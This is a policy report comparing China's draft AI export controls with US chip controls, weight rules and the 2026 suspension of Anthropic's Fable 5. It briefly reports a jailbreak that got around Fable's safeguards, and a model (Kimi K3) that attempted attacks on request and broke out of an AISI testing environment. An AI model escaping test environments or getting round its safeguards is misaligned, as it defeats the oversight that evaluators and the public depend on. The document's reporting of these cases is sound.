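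Sources disagree about how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the parameter test as applying to models also trained on sensitive "important data". ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on such data as a separate reason for control, as does *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), from the American law firm Akin. Their reading is more likely to be right, and under it Kimi K3 would meet the parameter test whatever data Moonshot had used.

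#### Computation and size

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has appeared in American rules, including a control on model weights that the US government has since rescinded. The largest Chinese training runs use only about a fifth of that much computation, which ChinaTalk attributes to China's shortage of computing power. The first test would therefore restrict little until Chinese developers get many more chips or train for longer.

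The second test covers models that the first misses. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, or fragment of text. The compute needed for training depends mainly on the size of this active part, and a common rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

As its name indicates, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount that People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives for a Singaporean model based on an earlier Qwen. Training would then have taken

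6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

a fifth of the threshold. If all 2.4 trillion parameters had been active, the same training would have taken about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or five times the threshold. With 95 billion active parameters, Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

Size is therefore the more useful test for Chinese models, but it is also easier to avoid, because a developer chooses how many parameters a model has and could stay just below the 2 trillion threshold. That may become harder as models grow. In October, DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai each had a model near or above 1 trillion parameters, but none above the threshold. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

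#### The world's top ten

The third test is much vaguer. A model qualifies if major testing organisations or large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, rank it in the world's top ten. The draft does not name a ranking. It lists overall performance, specialised abilities, global use, safety and training efficiency as possible measures, and allows others.

Rankings often disagree, as when Google fell from joint second to seventh place at Artificial Analysis. Some rank developers and others rank individual models. Z.ai came sixth in September's ranking of developers, but a list of individual models could include several from Anthropic and OpenAI, pushing Z.ai's best model out of the top ten. ChinaTalk warns that a model might need a licence if it ranks highly on even one narrow measure.

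If use is counted, weaker models that are cheap and popular could also qualify. In the week of 9 to 15 November, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. People's Daily reports that it was their 29th week in a row in the lead. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was well behind the best models in September, but a DeepSeek model might still qualify if enough people used it.

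Counting safety could mean that a developer that improved its model's safety enough to reach the top ten would need a licence to export it. MOFCOM could avoid this by using only capability measures in the final text.

The ranking test is also the only one of the three that depends on how a developer compares with its rivals. A small Chinese model could become subject to export controls because it overtook American models, then cease to be when the American models improved. Since the test applies at the time of export, a company signing a contract to deliver a model in six months might not know whether it would need a licence.

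### What else would need a licence

The draft also covers data, hacking tools, AI agents and hardware. This table gives the main AI entries, as Akin summarises them.

| Area | Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" | The same for "important data" |
| Hacking | Technology that generates and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
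| Agents | High-performance agents used in those same sensitive systems | Agents that plan, use tools or work together above set levels of performance |
| Detecting AI-made content | Systems that address risks from sending China's network data abroad | Other highly accurate detectors |
| Hardware | None | Design technology for certain AI and memory chips, and software that coordinates more than 10,000 AI chips |

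China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on such data could need a licence even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. One applies if anyone can legally obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the developer has taken safety measures, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data has not substantially improved research in the field concerned. Neither would exempt a model that met any of the three tests for large models.

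### Exceptions and easier routes

How a developer offers a restricted model abroad would determine whether it needed a licence. The table sets out what MOFCOM has proposed.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app, a website or another online service | No licence |
| They run a lightweight version on their own device | No licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
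| A foreign customer gets the weights and runs the full model | Licence |
| The developer releases it as open source | Automatic licence available |
| The technology is already public | No licence |

MOFCOM reasons that a user who sends questions to a model and receives answers does not obtain its technology. A company could therefore sell access to Kimi K3 worldwide without a licence. The firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal cautions that if the company also gave customers model files or technical documents, those might count as exports. It adds that MOFCOM has not fully defined "lightweight version", so a company cannot rely on that label alone.

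An automatic licence would still involve paperwork, but MOFCOM says that exports could go ahead essentially as soon as the company reported them. The same procedure would cover making chips abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. None of these exceptions is in force yet. They depend on the final catalogue and detailed procedures, and according to Akin, MOFCOM had not released all the details as of 20 November.

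If MOFCOM adopts the draft unchanged, selling access online would be the simplest way to offer a restricted model abroad. That might slightly encourage developers to keep their weights private. But automatic licences for open releases would limit the effect, and a developer would probably care more about revenue and publicity than about filing one extra form.

### Can a developer still publish new weights?

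The exception for public technology cannot cover the first release of new weights, because they are not public until their developer publishes them. The developer of a model that meets one of the three tests would have to rely on the automatic licence. MOFCOM has not made clear what conditions it would attach to that licence or whether it could refuse to grant it.

Some models might not qualify for an automatic licence. Akin says that the easier procedure applies only to restricted technologies, while the exception for public technology also covers banned ones. Read literally, the rules would forbid a developer from publishing a model that counted as banned hacking technology, but would no longer apply once the technology was public. It is also unclear when a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would count as hacking technology.

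It is similarly unclear whether the registration duty covers open-source releases, and companies have to judge for themselves. The duty applies when a company lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which an open licence does. MOFCOM's form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

Experience since October suggests that registration does not stop releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成開源和海外授权使用* relayed Yuyuan Tantian's claim that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing deals. Yuyuan Tantian is a state outlet with good reason to publicise a smooth start, so these two cases may not be typical.

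Moonshot's release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November is stronger evidence that developers could still publish a very large model under the temporary rules. People's Daily calls it the world's largest open model by number of parameters, so it must be larger than Kimi K3, which had more than 2 trillion parameters and was already above the proposed threshold. ChinaTalk points out that developers also have a reason to hurry, because weights published before the final rules would already be public when those rules took effect.

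### The reversed sale of Manus

Controls on weights would achieve little if a foreign company could buy the developer. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. After MOFCOM examined the deal, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, led a security review that resulted in the sale being reversed.

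Beijing relied on its power to review investments. ChinaTalk argues that it could use export controls instead under the draft. Deals that transfer ownership or control of technology in China to a foreign entity must already be registered, and they would need a licence once the catalogue is final. ChinaTalk adds that the company could not avoid the controls by moving its legal home abroad.

If a start-up began in China and took its code abroad, the move itself might have been an export, even if the start-up argued that it had developed its technology outside China. Founders and foreign buyers would therefore have to consider Beijing's approval much earlier, perhaps before the start-up moved.

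### What developers did in the autumn

Chinese developers changed some of their models in the weeks after the announcement. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg found in November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights.

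A user who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and recover what it already knows, but there is less to recover if the developer left material about attacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminated the risk. A skilled attacker might restore the ability by training the model further, and the knowledge that helps people defend a network often helps others attack it. Tests like AISI's would be needed to measure how much ability the companies removed.

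#### Did the draft cause the changes?

The draft gave developers a plausible reason to reduce their models' hacking abilities. A model that could attack critical infrastructure might fall under the proposed ban, which would make it ineligible for an automatic licence. Hy4 came out only a few weeks after the announcement, which left little time to retrain a large model, but Tencent could have started earlier if it knew what officials were considering.

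Developers had other reasons to act. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 would attempt attacks when asked, and it also broke out of one of AISI's testing environments. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be good enough at hacking, and later at biology, to do real harm.

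Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. The draft had not yet appeared, so it cannot have directly caused these steps, though the July meetings might have influenced them. In early November, the National Development and Reform Commission said it was speeding up new safety standards, so developers could expect pressure from more than one part of the government.

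Alibaba's decision is even harder to attribute to the draft. It had kept some of its best models closed before, and Webster thought it probably did so in spring 2026 for business reasons. It still had commercial motives in November. Its promise to make Qwen-3.8 open, apparently after Xi's speech, suggests that political signals also matter to it, but in that case the signal was to publish.

Webster's two signs give mixed evidence of state control. Alibaba's latest Qwen model was closed, but so were some of its earlier flagships. Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' abilities, but nothing public shows that the government required them to. The draft probably encouraged them to remove hacking skills, though they already had other reasons to do so. It explains less about why Alibaba closed its model, especially since Moonshot published the largest open model up to then that same month.

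### Why would Beijing want these controls?

#### Preventing misuse

MOFCOM says its main concern is safety. If criminals or other hostile groups got AI that writes and disguises malicious code, they could attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The proposed ban on such technology and the companies' cuts to their models' hacking abilities both fit this explanation well.

The rules for large models fit the aim of preventing misuse less well. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one foreign customer whose identity and plans officials could check, but could get an automatic licence to release the same weights to everyone, including criminals. If preventing misuse were the main aim, the open release would need closer examination. Training computation, size and rank are also only rough guides to danger, since a smaller model trained for hacking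 could be more harmful than a large general one.

#### Protecting intellectual property

In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), Chinese analysts emphasise keeping core technology in China. They argue that the country used to rely on imported technology but now exports its own, so it needs to update its controls. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, says the controls can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced Chinese technologies.

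This explanation fits the controls on source code, model designs and training methods, because these would help a rival build its own models. It also fits the Manus case, since Meta would have gained the company's technology as well as its products. Open releases often leave the training code and data secret, so a government could support open weights and still want to protect the methods behind them.

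ChinaTalk groups the entries on large models and chips mainly with intellectual property, and the entries on training data and hacking mainly with security. It also notes that Xi does not separate the two. In a 2020 speech, he described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, because it secures the technologies China has developed for itself.

#### Gaining leverage

China could also use the controls to bargain with other countries. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that the rest of the world depends on. In 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue. This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

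Beijing would gain little leverage by threatening to cut off access to models whose weights are already published. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, and Beijing cannot recall those copies. It could threaten to withhold later models, but foreign users could keep running the ones they had while they looked for alternatives. Private technology, such as chip designs and training methods, would give Beijing more to withhold.

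MOFCOM calls the controls a routine update and denies that they target any country. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) adds that every country has the right to control exports for national security. Other governments have such controls, but that does not show how Beijing intends to use its own. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the update was more than routine because it covers industries in which China has a growing advantage.

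China's treatment of the three industries partly supports Etzcorn's reading. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the proposed rules for solar technology appear to be the strictest, since they cover some factory equipment and include none of the exceptions or automatic licences offered for AI and biomedicine. Chinese companies have led the world in solar power for years, while Chinese AI developers still trail the best American ones. But Chinese AI companies also need foreigners to try their models and build on them, whereas solar manufacturers can sell panels abroad without sharing how they make them. Beijing would therefore have a reason to treat the two industries differently even if China led in both.

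## What does the United States control as the current leader?

The US government's strictest AI rules now cover chips and the computing power they provide. The government formally dropped its control on model weights, which it had never enforced, about a month after China proposed licences for the largest Chinese models. No binding federal rule governs when a company may release a model, but in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer.

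### The weight control of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It would have imposed the first US export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that decides which technologies companies need a licence to export. BIS lists these technologies by code, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the rule added the code 4E091 for weights.

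The code covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as in China's draft. The licence requirement for weights applied worldwide. According to Mondaq, chip exports to 19 low-risk destinations were generally unrestricted, exports to 25 embargoed ones (including China) were effectively prohibited, and every other country could buy chips up to a limit. In the rule, BIS also warned cloud companies to be suspicious of some foreign customers who wanted to train a model large enough for its weights to fall under the new code.

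According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, officials said they wanted to keep the most advanced models from people who might use them for biological or chemical weapons, hacking or mass surveillance. But they exempted open models. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain weights once their developer has published them. As a result, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone.

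In May 2024, when the government was still considering a control on closed models alone, Josep Bori, an analyst at GlobalData, told Verdict that it might achieve little because the industry was moving towards open ones. He was wrong about American companies, which have since kept their best models closed. But a foreign buyer can now download a Chinese model that trails the best American ones by roughly half a year, so a control on American weights would protect a lead of about that length.

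The industry complained mostly about chips. Jason Oxman, who heads a large technology trade group, said the government had rushed the rule and that it would discourage other countries from using American technology. Nvidia's Ned Finkle objected that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

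Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

The rule nevertheless remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Commerce Department told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that it had only begun to rescind it. According to Pillsbury, GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under a law that lets Congress review what agencies do, and BIS had not sent that instruction to Congress. For a year and a half, the United States therefore had a written control on model weights that officials were under orders not to apply.

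On 19 November 2026, BIS published a new rule on computing power, which it says formalises the rescission. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the country groups and a programme for approving trusted data centres among the parts removed, but it does not mention code 4E091. The code was part of the rescinded rule, so it was presumably removed too.

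### Control of computing power

Even without the Diffusion Rule, American companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

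The November rule is meant to end this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. It treats companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under US arms embargoes in the same way.

The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the data centre adds up the scores of all the chips that these customers can use. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores 15,832, so the limit is

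12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

National Law Review calculates that five racks of a newer Nvidia system would also exceed this limit. The Diffusion Rule had let each customer receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 advanced chips.

By a rough calculation, a Chinese company with 758 chips would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the largest known Chinese training runs. The H100's score corresponds to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 758 chips running at an assumed 40% of their top speed would together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A company at the limit could therefore run a model for customers or adjust an existing one, but could not train a competitive new one in a reasonable time.

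#### How the rule reaches remote access

The rule counts sites that share work over a network as one, so a data centre cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that computing power also counts if a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

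The rule also requires a chip seller to obtain evidence that the data centre it supplies knows who its users are and who owns those users. If the data centre refuses to provide this evidence, the law presumes that the seller knew about a violation, unless the seller can resolve the doubt first. Data centres that already provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

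The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

The rule has at least one large gap. It applies to chips that have left the country, so, according to National Law Review, its text does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States.

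The rule may also not fully survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over these sales, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

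The United States has also relaxed some of its chip controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The H200 has the same performance score as the H100. A Chinese developer might therefore get a licence to import the kind of chip that it would need a licence to rent in large numbers in Malaysia.

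### The suspension of Fable 5

The government has also influenced releases directly. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily tell American users from foreign ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

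The letter gave no details of the danger. The government later said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

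Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and Amazon sells its own AI services, so neither company's account is enough to establish how serious the jailbreak was. The government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a congressional committee that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks. He said CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is responsible for such assessments.

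#### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

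It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

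The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, so access does reveal some of the technology. But Harvard Law Review points out that BIS does not apply the rule on foreigners inside the country to finished software, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

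#### How it ended

The order lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos at first remained limited to approved American institutions, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

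OpenAI faced similar pressure but received no public order. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

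A June executive order asks developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Developers can decline, but S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer may not feel free to refuse.

### Who has to protect the weights from theft?

The Diffusion Rule would have imposed some security duties. BIS would have enforced conditions for storing the most advanced models safely, FedScoop reports. Trusted data centres would have had to meet basic security requirements from January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025). The rule, including these provisions, was not enforced.

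No general federal duty to protect weights appears to have replaced them. Export rules can limit whom a developer gives its weights to, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving them to a foreign employee would probably count as a release. These rules restrict deliberate sharing, but they don't specify how well a company must defend itself against hackers or dishonest staff.

The remaining measures are mostly voluntary. They include the leading companies' promises to the Biden White House and in Seoul to protect unreleased model weights, and the internal controls in the White House accord. California's SB 53 gives some legal force to security promises that a large developer includes in its published safety framework, but the developer decides what to promise.

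Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their model weights, which are very expensive to produce. But Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that companies had kept their promise to do so.

### Should the state do more?

The US government decides which foreigners may buy or rent large numbers of American chips, while AI developers decide whether to keep their models' weights secret and how well to guard them. The restriction on Fable 5 was an exception. It limited use of the model, whose weights never left the company. China's draft takes nearly the opposite approach. It would require a licence to send a leading model's weights to a foreign customer, but not to let foreigners use the model online.

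The theft of model weights is the best reason for a stronger state role. Chip controls make it hard for a rival to train a powerful model, but a rival that stole the weights could skip the training. It would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer. The developer would lose sales, while other people would suffer much of the damage if the thief used the model for attacks. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

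The government's handling of Fable 5 is an argument for clearer powers over releases as well. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Reddie adds that without such rules, companies decide who gets access to strategically important technology, and their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

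Opponents worry about how officials would use more power. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, nobody could release a new one, because every known safeguard has such weaknesses. A security researcher told Axios that restricting the best American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks as Chinese models improve. Kessler himself told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

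Foreign customers may also leave. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies and the economies that depended on them would be hurt if Washington could turn off American AI overnight. The warning is plausible because open Chinese models are good alternatives and nobody can switch them off. Mondaq reports that in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a major ranking of coding ability, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

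These objections apply much more to a power over releases than to a duty to guard weights. A security standard would not take a model away from any customer or require officials to judge how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. It would cost money and might slow researchers down, which would matter most to a company trying to catch up. Officials would also have to inspect the companies' security. BIS had already asked Congress in July to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, four months before it began policing who rents chips abroad.

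## What would happen to secrecy and state control if the lead changed hands?

China has never had the world's best general-purpose AI model, so nobody has seen how its government would treat one. If a Chinese developer took the lead, the strongest models would most likely be private, while weaker ones would remain open. The argument for this forecast is stronger than the evidence, most of which comes from other technologies or from the United States.

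### The argument for closure

A model that trails is hardly worth stealing, because a thief would rather have a better one. Leading developers would also learn little from its weights. Once the model is the best in the world, a rival that gets the weights catches up at once and can build on them. The developer would also lose more revenue by publishing the weights.

Chinese officials would gain a bargaining tool if Chinese models became the best, because foreign customers would have no equal substitute. If Beijing cut off new models today, those customers could switch to better American ones, though they might pay more. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing already sees hacking ability as a strategic asset as Chinese models close in on American ones, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

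*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that governments may encourage open weights for models up to certain levels of capability while protecting the most advanced models as national security assets.

State control may not depend on having the best model. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) predicts that Beijing may turn to graduated restrictions after three thresholds. These are roughly that the Chinese industry has consolidated, foreign users depend on Chinese technology, and AI has become so cheap that further free releases gain little. China could pass all three while American models are still ahead.

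### How China has treated other technologies

The history of China's technology export catalogue gives the argument some support. The government first issued it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). In December 2023, the government banned exports of technology for extracting and separating rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars, and for making some of the magnets. The Hindu reports that China accounted for 90% of the world's refined rare earth output at the time.

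In July 2025, the Chinese government expanded its catalogue of export-controlled technologies to include methods for making battery cathodes (the positive electrodes) and extracting lithium. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the additions as a sign that China was confident it led the world in these technologies.

But the catalogue can also shrink as China advances. The 2023 revision cut it from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The government added four items and deleted 34, including technology for making medical diagnostic devices. The date of a listing may not show when China began to protect a technology. Fastmarkets' *China adds technology, machinery for rare earth magnet production* reports that the magnet ban formalised restrictions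 that had existed for many years.

AI also differs from magnets and solar panels because many Chinese developers attract foreign users by giving the finished product away. The nearest equivalent to selling magnets is selling online access to a model, and the October draft would not require a licence for that. Officials also prepared the draft controls while Chinese models still trailed, rather than waiting for dominance.

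The ministries took about a year to finish the 2023 revision after publishing a draft, and just over six months to finish the 2025 one. At a similar pace, they would finish the AI additions between late April and October 2027.

### Two American precedents

#### Nuclear secrecy after 1945

In 1945, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made almost all information about nuclear weapons and fuel secret unless officials decided to release it. It also largely ended cooperation with Britain, a close ally whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The leader's behavior fits the argument for closure. Secrecy did not preserve the monopoly for long. The Soviet Union, which had spies in the American project, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

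The comparison with the atomic bomb programme fails in several ways. American scientists began to conceal their work around 1940 because they feared that Germany was ahead, not because they had a lead. The US government also owned the bomb programme and had no customers, while AI companies need people to use their models. And a country that learned how to build a bomb still needed uranium and huge factories, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. A government therefore has more reason to guard weights than it had to guard bomb designs.

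#### Encryption in the 1990s

The history of encryption suggests the opposite. In the early 1990s, American companies led the world in software, and the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies commonly exported products with 40-bit keys and sold 128-bit versions at home. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper might have to try 2⁸⁸ times as many to break the domestic version.

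The US export controls on encryption became hard to defend. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, and copies of PGP, a free American encryption program, had spread abroad since 1991. American software companies complained of lost sales, and some judges held that the Constitution protected source code as speech. The American software industry still led the world when the government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and removed most of the remaining limits on commercial products in 2000.

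A leading AI model would be much harder to replace than encryption software. The mathematics of encryption was public, so a good programmer anywhere could write a strong program, while training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Commercial pressure would also have a different effect. Software companies had to export their strong encryption programs to earn money from them, but an AI company can sell access and keep the weights, so it might lobby hard for the right to serve foreign customers and not care about open releases. Chinese developers are also less likely to win a case against their own government.

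Controls achieve little when customers can get something equally good elsewhere, so a government has less reason to withhold a model when its rival has a similar one.

### The case for continued openness

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have been predicting a Chinese crackdown on open models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. He compares these people to the American scholars who kept asking when a richer China would become a democracy. Both groups looked for the cause of an event they had little reason to expect.

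*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported on 8 July 2026 that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. Nine days later, Xi called for openness. The analysts were partly right, because the ministries proposed new controls in October, but the draft allowed automatic licences for open releases. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) concludes that Beijing is letting models flow while making clear that it can stop them.

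Some people used to expect China to build powerful AI in secret, as the United States built the atomic bomb. A commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post about failed forecasts, says people were surprised when Chinese AI turned out to be open. This is thin evidence, because the post mostly collects predictions that China would not compete, and several of the people it criticises deny that they were wrong.

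These failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who says closure is near. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if China led, because it has never been in the lead.

Beijing also gains influence from open models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten built a model on DeepSeek V3, partly with government money, and that Singapore built its flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement founding a Shanghai-based AI cooperation organisation, through which China can offer its models to other governments. According to The Strategist, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that openness has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to drop it.

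This influence might not protect open releases forever, because countries that build on Chinese models will want the next version, which Beijing could withhold. But withholding it would damage the trust that led them to choose Chinese models.

Chinese developers' openness may also be a response to American pressure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Z.ai and Moonshot moved from mixed strategies to more open ones, and argues that open models become more valuable when access to closed ones is uncertain. On this view, American restrictions could keep Chinese developers open even after they caught up.

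Webster doubts that Beijing will close models out of fear of dissidents, since it already watches the Chinese internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a more likely trigger would be a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that AI can help make a biological weapon. Even then, officials might require developers to remove the dangerous knowledge from their models instead of banning open releases.

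His last argument applies only while China is behind. If AI causes a new kind of disaster, American developers will probably encounter it first, and Beijing will then have several months to block a similar Chinese release. If China led, it would lose this warning, and its officials would be more likely to restrict the best models in advance.

### Three possible situations

In the table, "China ahead" means that a Chinese model has topped most major rankings for six months. "Near parity" means that neither country leads by more than about two months, and "widening US lead" means that the US leads by more than nine months. The percentages are rough judgements of how likely the forecast about weights is to hold a year after the situation begins.

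| | China ahead | Near parity | Widening US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | China's best models are private and its older ones open | Large Chinese cloud companies keep their best models private, while most start-ups publish theirs | Most Chinese start-ups still publish their best models, and American leaders do not |
| Published research | Chinese developers reveal little about training methods | Chinese developers publish their most valuable methods late | Chinese developers publish much more than American leaders |
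| Outside safety testing | Chinese evaluators get inside access, and foreigners test online | Foreigners can fully test only the open models | Foreigners test Chinese weights, and chosen evaluators work inside American companies |
| Probability | 75% | 60% | 75% |
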